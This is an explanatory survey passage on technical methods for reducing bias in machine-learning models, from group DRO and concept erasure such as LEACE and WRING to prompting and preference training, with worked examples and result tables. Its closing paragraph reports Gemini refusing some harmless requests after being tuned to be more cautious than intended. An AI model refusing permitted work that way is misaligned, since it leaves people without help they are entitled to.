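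At first, group DRO barely helped on two of the three tasks. A large neural network can fit every training example almost perfectly, including the rare ones. Its loss is then close to zero for every group, so group DRO has little left to reduce. The network may have memorised the 56 unusual waterbirds without learning anything that helps it recognise new ones.

Sagawa and colleagues solved the problem by preventing the network from fitting the training data perfectly. They either penalised large weights much more strongly or stopped training early. The table shows accuracy on new examples.

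| Task | Training | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Full | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Stopped early | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour | Full | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Hair colour | Stopped early | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Inference | Full | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
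| Inference | Stopped early | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Group DRO with early stopping more than doubled worst-group accuracy for hair colour compared with full ordinary training, while average accuracy fell by 3 points. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy by 26 points and lowered average accuracy by 4.1 points. With early stopping but without group DRO, the network correctly classified only 6.7% of the rare birds in its worst group, which fits Yang and Dziugaite's finding that networks learn simple spurious features early in training.

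Small groups remain harder to generalise from. In one Waterbirds model, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on new pictures than on training pictures, compared with 1 point lower for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore proposed adding C/√n to the loss of each group, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant the developer chooses. A group of 100 gets an extra C/10 and a group of 10,000 gets C/100, so training gives more weight to the small group.

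These gains were found in experiments and are not guaranteed. Khani and Liang proved that balancing a spurious feature can either help or hurt, and their proof also applies to reweighted data.

### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO trains the whole network differently, which may be unnecessary. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found that networks often learn the core features even with ordinary training. They get the rare groups wrong because the last layer, which combines the features into an answer, gives too much weight to the spurious ones. The paper's remedy is to retrain only the last layer on a small dataset in which the groups are balanced.

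Suppose the earlier layers reduce each picture to two numbers. "Bird" is +1 for a waterbird's body and −1 for a landbird's, and "background" is +1 for water and −1 for land. The last layer calculates 1 × bird + 2 × background and answers "waterbird" if the total is positive. A waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the answer is wrong. In a balanced set, the background doesn't help predict the answer, so retraining moves the background's weight towards zero. With a weight of zero, the same picture scores 1, and the network answers correctly using information about the bird that it already had.

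Balancing the training data can improve a hiring model's decisions without erasing gender from its representations, which avoids the risk of erasing useful information along with it. But gender can still be read from those representations, so later fine-tuning on unbalanced data could restore the weight the model used to give it.

It also cannot supply a feature that the network never learned. As discussed in an earlier section, the deeper layers of some image networks partly lose the core features when the network learns a spurious one. A developer can check for this problem by testing whether the retrained model does well on the groups it used to get wrong.

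### Which group labels the methods need

Group DRO needs the right answer and the spurious attribute for every training example, but not for the examples the model is given once it is in use. Retraining the last layer needs both only for the small balanced set. Word swapping needs no labels for individual people, but someone has to write the list of word pairs. An employer may have no records of an attribute such as race, and no list of words would cover race as well as pronouns cover gender.

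The number of groups also doubles with each yes-or-no attribute. With two possible answers, one attribute gives four groups and ten give 2,048. In the car pictures that Li, Evtimov and colleagues used, 5% of city cars had a country background and 5% had a country object beside them. If the two vary independently, only 10 in every 4,000 city cars have both, which is very little data for learning that group. Labelling only one attribute to save work is risky, because their network relied more on the object once they had balanced the background.

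Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *Robust Debias*, try to handle several kinds of bias with less information. Their method needs no list of word pairs, but it does need a label for the kind of characteristic each sentence is about. They fine-tune BERT and three related language models to fill in missing words in about 157,000 sentences that mention gender, race or religion. A small additional network groups the sentences by their representations, giving more weight to the rarer subjects. Training then concentrates on the highest-loss sentences in each group. The table shows the results on StereoSet, where the ideal stereotype score is 50% and a higher language score is better.

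| Fine-tuning | BERT, stereotype | BERT, language | RoBERTa, stereotype | RoBERTa, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2% | 83.8% | 65.1% | 89.1% |
| Group DRO | 59.8% | 84.7% | 58.6% | 89.0% |
| RobustDebias | 52.3% | 85.4% | 54.9% | 90.0% |

RobustDebias brought the stereotype score closest to 50% on both models without reducing the language score, so the improvement did not come from making the models worse at language. Standard group DRO helped RoBERTa but not BERT. Its groups here were subjects, such as gender and religion, and a model can do equally well on sentences about each subject without treating men and women alike.

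In a harder test, Gandhi and colleagues added over 500,000 sentences about age, body type and disability, so that gender, race and religion became minority subjects. BERT's stereotype score was 56.5% with RobustDebias and 63.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. They fine-tuned each model only once per method, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. All their tests measure word probabilities or representations, and none measures bias in decisions about people, such as a gender gap in recognising professions.

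## Erasing a concept from a model's internal representations

A model trained on balanced data usually still encodes gender in its representations. Concept erasure changes the representations so that nobody can read a chosen concept, such as gender, from them. A developer can apply it to a finished model and usually needs only examples labelled for the concept.

### Subtracting a gender direction

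Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) developed the best-known early method, hard debiasing, for word vectors. As Gonen and Goldberg describe it, the method has three steps:

1. Subtract the vectors in ten pairs such as "he" and "she", and find the single direction that best fits the ten differences.
2. Remove the component along this direction from every word that is not gendered by definition.
3. Adjust dozens of gendered pairs so that every neutral word is equally close to both words in a pair.

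If g is the gender direction, scaled to length 1, and v is a word's vector, the second step is:

new vector = v − (v · g) × g

Suppose g is (0.8, 0.6), pointing towards the male side, and the vector for "nurse" is (−1, 0.5). The component of "nurse" along g is −1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.5, which is on the female side. Subtracting −0.5 × (0.8, 0.6) from the vector gives (−0.6, 0.8), whose component along g is zero. The table shows the same calculation for two other words.

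| Word | Original vector | Component along g | New vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (−1, 0.5) | −0.5 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Receptionist | (−0.9, 0.7) | −0.3 | (−0.66, 0.88) |
| Engineer | (1, −0.5) | 0.5 | (0.6, −0.8) |

None of the new vectors leans towards either gender, but "nurse" is still next to "receptionist" and far from "engineer". Anyone who knows that "receptionist" used to lean female can guess that "nurse" did too.

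Gonen and Goldberg found that the same thing happens in real word vectors. They took the 500 words that had leaned most strongly male and the 500 most strongly female, excluding words that are gendered by definition. A clustering program divided these 1,000 words into two groups by their new vectors alone. In another test, they trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words and used it to predict the original lean of the other 4,000. They also tested a 2018 method that trains new GloVe vectors with most of the gender information in the last number, which the user can delete.

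| Test | Before hard debiasing | After hard debiasing | Ordinary GloVe | GloVe with gender deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words clustered by gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Gender recovered by classifier | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Both tests use the most gendered words, so gender is probably harder to recover for a typical word. But the most gendered words are also the most likely to cause harm. Gonen and Goldberg argue that real discrimination is more likely to come from links between words that are only implicitly gendered than from the closeness of "nurse" to "she". A program that screens CVs could learn to mark down one such word and then its neighbours.

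### Iterated projection

Hard debiasing removes only the direction that separates words like "he" and "she", although other directions may also encode gender. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed iterative nullspace projection, which searches for those other directions. It trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the representations, removes the direction the classifier used, and trains a new classifier on what is left. The method repeats these steps until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the same gender.

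Each round removes another direction, which may also carry useful information. In a test on BERT, researchers used the method to remove each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. After 20 rounds, it had removed 360 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's representations, and a linear classifier could still predict the part of speech better than always guessing the same one. Losing useful information in this way may explain why the method raised GPT-2's perplexity in the comparison by Meade and colleagues.

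### LEACE

The BERT test comes from *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), which gives a one-step method for erasing a concept. The method relies on a theorem that representations have linear guardedness exactly when every group has the same average representation.

Equal averages are enough because a linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average representation. If men and women have the same average representation, the predictor's average output is the same for both. With the usual (convex) losses, predictions that vary around an average never have a lower expected loss than the average itself, so giving everyone the same prediction would do at least as well. If the averages differ, a small weight along the difference lowers the cross-entropy loss.

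Many transformations make the averages equal. LEACE is the linear one that changes the representations least, measured by the average squared distance:

r(x) = x − A⁻¹PA(x − μ)

Here x is a representation and μ is the average representation. A rescales the representations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that distinguishes the groups' averages, and A⁻¹ reverses the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from x.

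In a made-up example with equal numbers of men and women, 80% of the men and 20% of the women are surgeons, and the rest are nurses. Each person's representation is (W, Z), where W is 1 for surgeons and 0 for nurses, and Z is 1 for men and 0 for women. The average is (0.8, 1) for men and (0.2, 0) for women, a difference of (0.6, 1). In this case, LEACE subtracts (0.6, 1) × (Z − 0.5) from each representation.

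| Person | Share of people | Before LEACE | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | 40% | (1, 1) | (0.7, 0.5) |
| Female surgeon | 10% | (1, 0) | (1.3, 0.5) |
| Male nurse | 10% | (0, 1) | (−0.3, 0.5) |
| Female nurse | 40% | (0, 0) | (0.3, 0.5) |

Both groups now have an average of (0.5, 0.5), and the average squared change is 0.34. Removing the same difference with a perpendicular projection, the kind used in hard debiasing, would also make the averages equal, but the average squared change would be 0.38.

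Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT's representations of the *Bias in Bios* biographies. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 19.8 percentage points to 8.4. When the researchers refitted the classifier to the erased representations, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 15.8 points. LEACE equalises the average representations of all men and all women, but this gap compares men and women in the same profession, so LEACE does not guarantee to close it.

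LEACE removes so little that a developer can apply it to each layer of a language model in turn. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from LLaMA 7B this way, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. An older method that also guarantees linear guardedness raised it to 3.24, while removing random directions had no effect. The model evidently relies on some of this grammatical information, but much of the older method's damage was avoidable. The researchers did not test the layer-by-layer version on gender.

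### What nonlinear readers can recover

In the example with surgeons and nurses, anyone with the table can still identify every person's gender after LEACE. People whose first number is 1.3 or 0.3 are women, and those with 0.7 or −0.3 are men. A linear predictor cannot express this rule because the genders alternate as the number increases, but a small neural network can.

Even for linear predictors, the guarantee covers the average loss, not every possible cut-off. Guessing that everyone above 1 is a woman and everyone else is a man would be right about 60% of the people, while a constant guess is right about only half. The guarantee is also exact only for the data used to fit LEACE.

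He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured how much information LEACE leaves behind. They used four image models and 85 pairs of attributes from the CelebA photographs, such as smiling and high cheekbones, with one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the concept to erase. Their measure was AUROC, a standard score for how often a classifier rates a person with the erased attribute higher than a person without it. Chance is 50%.

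On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear reader scored exactly 50%, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, linear readers scored between 53.8% and 55.4%, depending on the image model, and small neural networks scored between 86.3% and 90.3%. A developer who tested only linear readers would wrongly conclude that the attribute was almost gone.

Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the representations, unless the developer knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the representations could contain the concept in a form as hard to detect as the content of an encrypted message.

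### The conflict between erasing a concept and keeping the task

Equalising the averages of two groups also has a drawback whenever the groups differ in what the model is supposed to predict. In the example of the surgeons and nurses, any linear score has the form aW + bZ, apart from an added constant. Its average is 0.8a + b for men and 0.2a for women, so the averages are equal only if b = −0.6a, which makes the score a multiple of W − 0.6Z. Among surgeons, W − 0.6Z is 0.4 for men and 1 for women, so the gender of anyone known to be a surgeon can still be read from the score.

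He and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the task and the concept are associated. Suppose a score averages g₁ among surgeons and g₀ among nurses, regardless of gender. If the share of surgeons is β higher among men than among women, the men's average score is β × (g₁ − g₀) higher than the women's. Linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero. So either β is zero, meaning surgeons are equally common in both groups, or g₁ equals g₀, meaning the score does not distinguish surgeons from nurses on average.

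A developer therefore has to choose between hiding gender across the whole population and hiding it among people in the same profession, because no linear score can do both and still carry information about the profession. Zhao and Gordon's minimum error for equal approval rates also comes from a difference in base rates.

Erasure mainly reduces accuracy for people who fit the pattern, here male surgeons and female nurses. Before LEACE, the first number in the representation is 1 higher for every surgeon than for every nurse. After LEACE, the difference is 0.4 between a male surgeon and a female nurse, and 1.6 between a female surgeon and a male nurse. Real representations are noisy, so a smaller difference means more mistakes. Suppose the scores follow bell curves, and a classifier ranks a surgeon above a nurse of the same gender 92% of the time. He and colleagues' formula predicts that,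 after erasure, it will rank a male surgeon above a female nurse only 71% of the time, and a female surgeon above a male nurse 99% of the time. Male surgeon and female nurse pairs are far more common, so overall performance falls.

### Erasing within each class

TC-LEACE, He and colleagues' alternative, equalises the groups' averages separately within each class of the task. In the example, male and female surgeons differ by (0, 1), and so do male and female nurses. TC-LEACE removes this difference and leaves W intact. All surgeons then have the same representation, whatever their gender. Guessing that every surgeon is a man would still be right 80% of the time, but that guess uses only the profession.

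The researchers tested both erasers on a medical privacy problem. A hospital wants to share representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, without revealing which patients have had a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. The test used 19,237 X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. The table shows AUROC scores for new patients. The scores for the tube compare only images with the same diagnosis.

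| What the reader predicts | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear reader | 90.7% | 73.1% | 86.5% |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 91.8% | 89.7% | 90.3% |
| Tube, linear reader | 82.2% | 60.6% | 62.4% |
| Tube, best reader | 87.0% | 77.1% | 76.7% |

TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the diagnostic accuracy loss that LEACE caused in linear classifiers, and it hid the tube from them about as well as LEACE did. Neither method hid the tube well from nonlinear classifiers. The neural network lost little diagnostic accuracy even with LEACE, because it could recover information that LEACE had hidden only from linear classifiers.

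After LEACE, the best reader still scored 77.1% at detecting the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. A common privacy check would have missed this remaining leak. It compares how well someone can detect the tube from the representations with how well they could guess it from the diagnosis alone. These scores were 80.4% and 88.6%, so the representations appeared to add nothing beyond the diagnosis. The check would also rank TC-LEACE as the leakier of the two erasers, at 85.7%, because TC-LEACE is designed to keep the link between tubes and collapsed lungs.

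Another method, which other researchers had proposed for medical images, subtracts the average difference between the groups from each record. On these X-rays, it made a neural network 6.6 to 14.2 points better at detecting the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

TC-LEACE is mainly useful when the task and the concept are strongly associated. On the most strongly associated third of the CelebA pairs, it avoided about two thirds of the loss from comparisons between groups. On the most weakly associated third, it did slightly worse than LEACE, and its advantage across all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A developer can estimate in advance whether TC-LEACE is worth using. He et al. used the original representations to predict how much LEACE would harm linear readers, with an average error of about 0.3 points for comparisons between groups.

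Fitting TC-LEACE requires examples of every combination of class and group, and these can be scarce. Only 170 of the X-rays showed a tube without a collapsed lung. TC-LEACE also treats the task labels as correct, so if a prejudiced employer had labelled capable women as unsuitable, it would preserve the association between gender and those labels.

### Keeping the link to the task

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE, first posted as SPLICE. Like LEACE, it satisfies linear guardedness, but it also exactly preserves the covariance between the representations and the task label. Among the projections that meet both conditions, it changes the representations least.

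In the example with surgeons and nurses, SPLINCE must use a multiple of the score W − 0.6Z, because only multiples of it have equal averages. It multiplies the variation in this score by about 1.56, which restores the first number's original covariance with the profession. A classifier retrained on the new representations would divide its weight by 1.56 and make the same predictions as before. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that if two projections remove the same directions, a linear classifier retrained without a penalty on large weights makes identical predictions with either one.

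The choice of projection matters if the classifier is penalised for large weights, because a stronger signal needs smaller weights. Holstege and colleagues tested this by predicting whether a biography was of a professor, after varying how strongly that job was correlated with gender in the training data. As the correlation became stronger, SPLINCE increasingly outperformed LEACE in average and worst-group accuracy on balanced test data.

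The choice also matters if nobody retrains the model, as is usual with a large language model. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models prompts such as "the plumber wanted that" and measured the odds that the next word would be "he" rather than "she". Each occupation had one score for its stereotype ("plumber" is stereotypically male) and another for its factual gender ("waiter" is male and "waitress" is female). The table shows the factor by which a one-unit rise in each score multiplies the odds of "he", so a value of 1 means no effect.

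| Model | Treatment | Stereotype | Factual gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| Llama 2 7B | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| Llama 2 7B | SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Llama 3 8B | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| Llama 3 8B | SPLINCE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

Both methods slightly over-corrected the stereotype, since their values are below 1. SPLINCE kept more of the factual information than LEACE, and it made Llama 2 rely on that information more than before. SPLINCE sometimes failed in a model's middle layers, because preserving the covariance can require large changes to the representations.

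The conflict that He and colleagues proved still applies to SPLINCE. On the X-rays, the performance of retrained linear readers differed by at most 0.9 points between SPLINCE and LEACE.

### Nonlinear erasure

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, aim to stop nonlinear readers as well. They train two networks together. An encoder turns each representation into a new one, and a decoder has to reconstruct the original from the new representation and the person's gender. The training loss is:

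loss = reconstruction error + λ × dependence between the new representation and gender

Because the decoder already receives the gender, the encoder can leave it out without making the reconstruction worse, but it has to keep everything else the decoder needs. A larger λ puts more weight on erasure and less on reconstruction. After training, the developer uses only the encoder's output.

Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the new representation is independent of gender, no classifier of any kind can recover gender from it, and no other representation independent of gender retains more information about the original. The proof does not guarantee that training will meet these conditions. It also assumes that everything else in the original representation is independent of gender, which is false if, for example, most surgeons are men. In a simulation, small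 departures from this assumption caused only small losses.

On BERT's representations of the biographies, the method reduced gender prediction accuracy to about 56%, which is close to chance. Profession accuracy was about 74%, compared with 61% for the best earlier method at a similar level of erasure, even though the earlier method used profession labels and the new one did not. On a LLaMA model's representations, profession accuracy was higher, at about 81%, but so was gender accuracy, at about 63%.

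Stronger erasure still conflicts with the task. He and colleagues prove a version of their result for complete independence. If a representation is independent of gender but still carries information about a profession associated with gender, it must reveal something about gender among people in the same profession. A developer who wants a classifier to treat male and female surgeons alike would still have to erase gender within each profession.

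### How removing one bias can strengthen another

Researchers also use projection on models that connect images with text, such as the widely used CLIP, which represents both as vectors in the same space. To search a collection for "a photo of a nurse", a program converts the phrase to a vector and returns the images whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to it. If the phrase's vector is skewed towards women, the results will contain too many women.

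Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, removed such a bias by projecting out directions estimated from text prompts. Projection alone did not improve performance in some of their tests, which they attribute to errors in the estimated directions. They therefore calibrated the projection with pairs of prompts that should mean the same thing once the unwanted attribute is removed.

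In *BendVLM*, Gerych, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that projection can worsen the bias it targets. They used negative words such as "delinquent" to search a collection of portraits, then compared each gender's share of the results with its share of the collection. With one version of CLIP, the over-represented gender exceeded its share by about 40% before projection and 68% afterwards. With a larger version, projection reduced the excess from about 35% to 17%. A phrase that is neutral along a direction found in text can still be closer to pictures of one gender.

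Their own method, BendVLM, tailors the projection to each search and then adds a second step. It finds the most relevant pictures of men and women in a labelled reference set and adjusts the phrase's vector until its average similarity to each group is the same. This reduced the excess to less than 10% with both versions of CLIP.

The researchers then removed gender bias from searches about hair colour and measured the racial balance of the results. Both measures of racial skew rose by 36% with plain projection and by about 45% with the calibrated version, and they also rose with the full BendVLM method. Racial skew did not rise when the researchers used only BendVLM's second step, without the projection, which suggests that the projection caused the problem. Li, Evtimov and colleagues had found a similar effect in image classifiers, where removing the link with the background increased reliance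 on nearby objects.

Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *Wring Out the Bias*, give one explanation of why removing gender by projection can strengthen other associations. Cosine similarity depends on a vector's direction, not its length. Projection shortens the vector, so the parts that remain have more influence on its direction. If the original vector has length 1 and the removed part has length 0.6, the rest has length √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8. The vector's cosine similarity to any direction unrelated to gender then grows by a factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25.

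Their alternative, WRING, rotates the vector instead of shortening it:

new vector = v − Pv + |Pv| × w

Here Pv is the part of v that lies in the space of gender directions, and |Pv| is its length. The vector w has length 1, lies in the same space and is equally similar to every gender. WRING therefore replaces the biased part with a neutral part of the same length. The table shows both methods applied to a made-up phrase that leans towards "man" and slightly towards one race, assuming the directions for "man", "woman" and race are all perpendicular to each other.

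| Treatment | Similarity to "man" | Similarity to "woman" | Racial lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Projection | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| WRING | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.20 |

This explanation may not fully account for the BendVLM result. Multiplying all of a phrase's similarities by 1.25 does not change which images come first in a search, although it can affect the result when a program compares several phrases, for example to choose a label for an image. The extra racial skew in the search results may instead occur because race and other features have more influence on the order of the images once gender no longer affects it.

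WRING is guaranteed to leave other biases unchanged only if their directions are perpendicular to the one it treats. The researchers found that gender and race were nearly perpendicular in two collections of portraits, but concepts overlapped more in a collection of fashion photographs. In a simulation with overlapping concepts, WRING and projection both changed the other bias, but projection increased it more.

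MIT EECS's *Solving the "Whac-a-mole dilemma"* (2026) reports that WRING significantly reduced the targeted bias without increasing others. So far, the researchers have applied it only to CLIP models, and Gerych describes generative language models as the next step. WRING makes a phrase equally similar to "man" and "woman", but it does not erase gender from the representations, and anyone can still read gender from the image vectors.

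Other recent methods for CLIP have reduced accuracy considerably. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) compared several on one version of CLIP. On CelebA, four methods lowered the F1 score from 60.7 to about 56 and the largest gap between demographic groups from 30.0 points to between 21.4 and 24.9. On another set of photographs, they lowered the F1 score from 59.2 to about 50 but reduced the largest gap by only about 2 points.

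## Instructions and preference training

Concept erasure changes a model's representations, but chatbot developers more often work on its inputs and outputs. They can add an instruction to the prompt, fine-tune the model on fair answers, or use preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

### What each method changes

The prompt is all the text a model receives, including any instructions the developer adds to the user's question. An instruction such as "ignore the applicant's race" changes the prompt but not the model's weights, so the old behaviour returns if someone deletes the instruction.

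Fine-tuning does change the weights, by training the model to give suitable answers a higher probability. For example, after "The physicist was getting ready to go to work", the answer might describe a young woman with perfect vision. Preference training adds a worse answer to each example, such as one that describes an older white man with glasses. A common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), compares the model with a copy from before the training:

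margin = k × [ln(new ÷ old probability of better answer) − ln(new ÷ old probability of worse answer)]

loss = ln(1 + e^(−margin))

The developer chooses the constant k. The margin starts at zero, which gives a loss of 0.69. With k set to 0.1, if training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the margin rises to 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63.

The loss depends only on the probabilities of the answers, so a model that no longer associates physicists with men could have the same loss as one that keeps the association but has learned not to express it in reply to prompts like these.

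### Eight methods on one measure

In *BiasFreeBench*, Xu and colleagues compared four kinds of prompt and four kinds of training on seven language models. They used the BBQ questions that lack the information needed for an answer, and a set of five-turn conversations in which they judged only the last reply. Their measure is the share of replies that are not stereotypical:

bias-free score = (anti-stereotypical replies + replies that avoid choosing) ÷ all replies

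The table shows results for two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The last column is Llama's accuracy on two-option questions about cause and effect, which are unrelated to bias.

| Method | Llama, BBQ | Mistral, BBQ | Llama, conversations | Mistral, conversations | Llama, cause and effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 81.2% | 76.8% | 73.3% | 94% |
| Prompt: warning about bias | 52.6% | 91.6% | 89.2% | 92.7% | Not tested |
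| Prompt: reason step by step to avoid bias | 82.8% | 92.6% | 94.4% | 95.9% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuning | 52.1% | 81.2% | 82.1% | 78.7% | 94% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 58.6% | 85.9% | 82.5% | 82.1% | 93% |
| Safe RLHF | 46.1% | 47.3% | 88.7% | 40.1% | 97% |
| Task vector | 82.8% | 90.0% | 80.6% | 86.1% | 60% |

Preference training beat plain fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons, perhaps because it also teaches the model what to avoid. The gains were modest. On BBQ, preference training raised the scores of four models by 4.6 to 6.8 points and lowered those of two others, while fine-tuning lowered the scores of five of the six. Preference training on gender examples alone worked about as well as training on every type of bias, so its effect extended beyond the stereotypes in the training data.

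Safe RLHF uses separate models to score how helpful and how harmful an answer is, then trains the chatbot to be helpful within a limit on harm. It lowered the bias-free score in seven of eight comparisons. Xu and colleagues suspect that the reward for helpfulness made the models more decisive, since the models replied less often that they could not tell.

The task vector method first trains a copy of the model to give biased answers, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model's weights. This greatly improved several BBQ scores, but it reduced Llama's accuracy on a cause-and-effect test to 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Llama's accuracy also fell by 22.6 points on a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Neither fine-tuning nor DPO changed any model's accuracy on these two tests by more than two points.

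On average, prompts scored higher than training for every model that received both. Larger versions of the Qwen2.5 model also benefited more from prompts, while the effect of training stayed about the same. Some prompts had drawbacks. One method asked the model to rewrite the user's question without bias before answering it. In long conversations, this sometimes changed the question's meaning, and 3.8% of the replies no longer matched what the user had asked.

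The bias-free score does not detect over-correction. A model that always called the wheelchair user productive and never the jogger would score 100%, though its guesses would be as unfair as those of a model that did the reverse. The training examples encourage such guesses, because the preferred answer about the physicist reverses the stereotype instead of being neutral. Caution is also always safe on these BBQ questions, because none of them gives enough information to answer. An instruction that works here can therefore fail elsewhere. Anti-bias prompts have made models deny real group differences, and they have failed in realistic hiring tests, which the next section covers.

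### Training a model to correct its own reasoning

When a model reasons in text before it answers, a stereotype early in that text can affect everything after it. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Debias* by writing the first step of the model's reasoning themselves. In one example, a model had to compare two candidates for chief executive, an "ambitious" man and a "supportive" woman. The researchers started its reasoning with the claim that the job requires dominance, which favours the man. Models often went on to reach a biased conclusion. In 11.8% to 32.6% of cases, depending on the model and test, they wrote a word such as "wait" or "but", yet they usually went on to justify the stereotype.

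Asking a model to check its finished answer had mixed results. Across eight tests of fairness and reasoning, the average score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fell from 77.5 to 64.0 when it tried to correct itself. In *BiasFreeBench*, however, asking the same model to reflect raised its BBQ score from 50.3% to 91.3%. Much of the difference is probably due to scoring, because *BiasFreeBench* gives full marks for declining to choose, while a model that becomes too cautious loses marks on questions that have a right answer.

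Feng and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-8B to make corrections, in three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model on BBQ questions, both to answer them fairly and to revise a biased answer.
2. Apply preference training only to the text that follows the first stereotyped step, so that the training does not penalise the sound reasoning before it.
3. Force the model to start from a stereotype on new, unlabelled questions, let it revise its answer several times, and train on the final revision if the answer has stopped changing.

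The second stage also discourages the model from improving only on easy examples. It uses an index equal to the square of the sum of the margins, divided by the number of examples times the sum of the squared margins. For two examples, margins of 3 and 1 give 16 ÷ (2 × 10) = 0.8, while margins of 2 and 2 give the maximum of 1. The training favours the second result, although the total margin is the same.

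After training, the model's average score was 81.7, and self-correction now raised it to 82.1. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 87.2% to 89.5%, so the training did not weaken the model's reasoning. When the researchers applied the preference loss to whole answers instead, the average fell by 2.3 points.

However, the model's reasoning still contained stereotypes after training. On 1,000 BBQ questions, errors fell from 89 to 26, and errors with stereotyped reasoning fell from about 26 to 6. But the share of reasoning steps that relied on a stereotype fell only from 9.3% to 8.0%. The model seems to have become better at reaching a fair answer despite such steps. Some of the gain may also come from familiarity with BBQ questions, which the training used. Results varied on tests that the training did not use. The score rose from 52.2 to 65.8 on one built from credit records but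 fell from 72.4 to 71.9 on one about online comments.

### When a model does not register race

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that post-training can reduce one kind of bias while increasing another. They compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the version Meta had post-trained to follow instructions and behave safely. In explicit prompts, they asked the model how far it agreed with a statement, such as one linking "black" with "revolver" and "white" with "wallet". In implicit prompts, they asked it to pair the words itself.

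Post-training reduced biased answers to the explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%. But on the implicit prompts, where random pairing would give 50%, it raised the share of answers that linked "black" with weapons, guilt or negative words from 64.1% to 91.4%.

To find out why, the researchers examined a smaller version of Llama 3. They copied its internal representation of "black" or "white" from a pairing prompt and inserted it into a question that asked whether a blank referred to race or colour. They then calculated:

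race-blind score = change in probability of "color" − change in probability of "race"

The post-trained model scored 0.188 on the ambiguous words, almost the same as the 0.189 it scored when the prompt made clear that they were colours. It scored −0.345 on names that suggest a race, such as DeShawn and Jake. The base model scored −0.022 on the ambiguous words, so it represented both meanings about equally. Sun and colleagues propose that post-training had taught the model to avoid racial bias only when it detects that race is involved, so interpreting "black" as a colour does not trigger the safeguard.

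They tested this explanation by making the model more aware of race. They fine-tuned its earlier layers on 431 examples that paired an ambiguous use of "black" and "white" with a reply about race. Implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 42.3%, and explicit bias fell from 61.1% to 11.5%. Fine-tuning every layer cut explicit bias to 0.5%, but the model then gave no clear answer to 16.8% of the prompts.

The 91.4% figure may partly reflect other meanings of the colour words, such as the one in "black mood", as in Bai and colleagues' word tests, so it does not show that post-training made the model more prejudiced against black people. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased if someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. When the prompts used names instead, the post-trained model linked the black names with the negative words only 38.5% of the time, a slight bias in the opposite direction.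 The experiments do support the idea that the safeguard depends on recognising the subject. This would also explain why, in Hofmann and colleagues' study, training on human feedback reduced open racism but not prejudice against a dialect. Sun and colleagues studied only one family of models and one pair of ambiguous words.

### Over-correction

The best-known over-correction occurred in February 2024, when Google's Gemini generated pictures of racially diverse Nazis. Google then stopped the model from generating pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior executive, explained in a company blog post that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. He said the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

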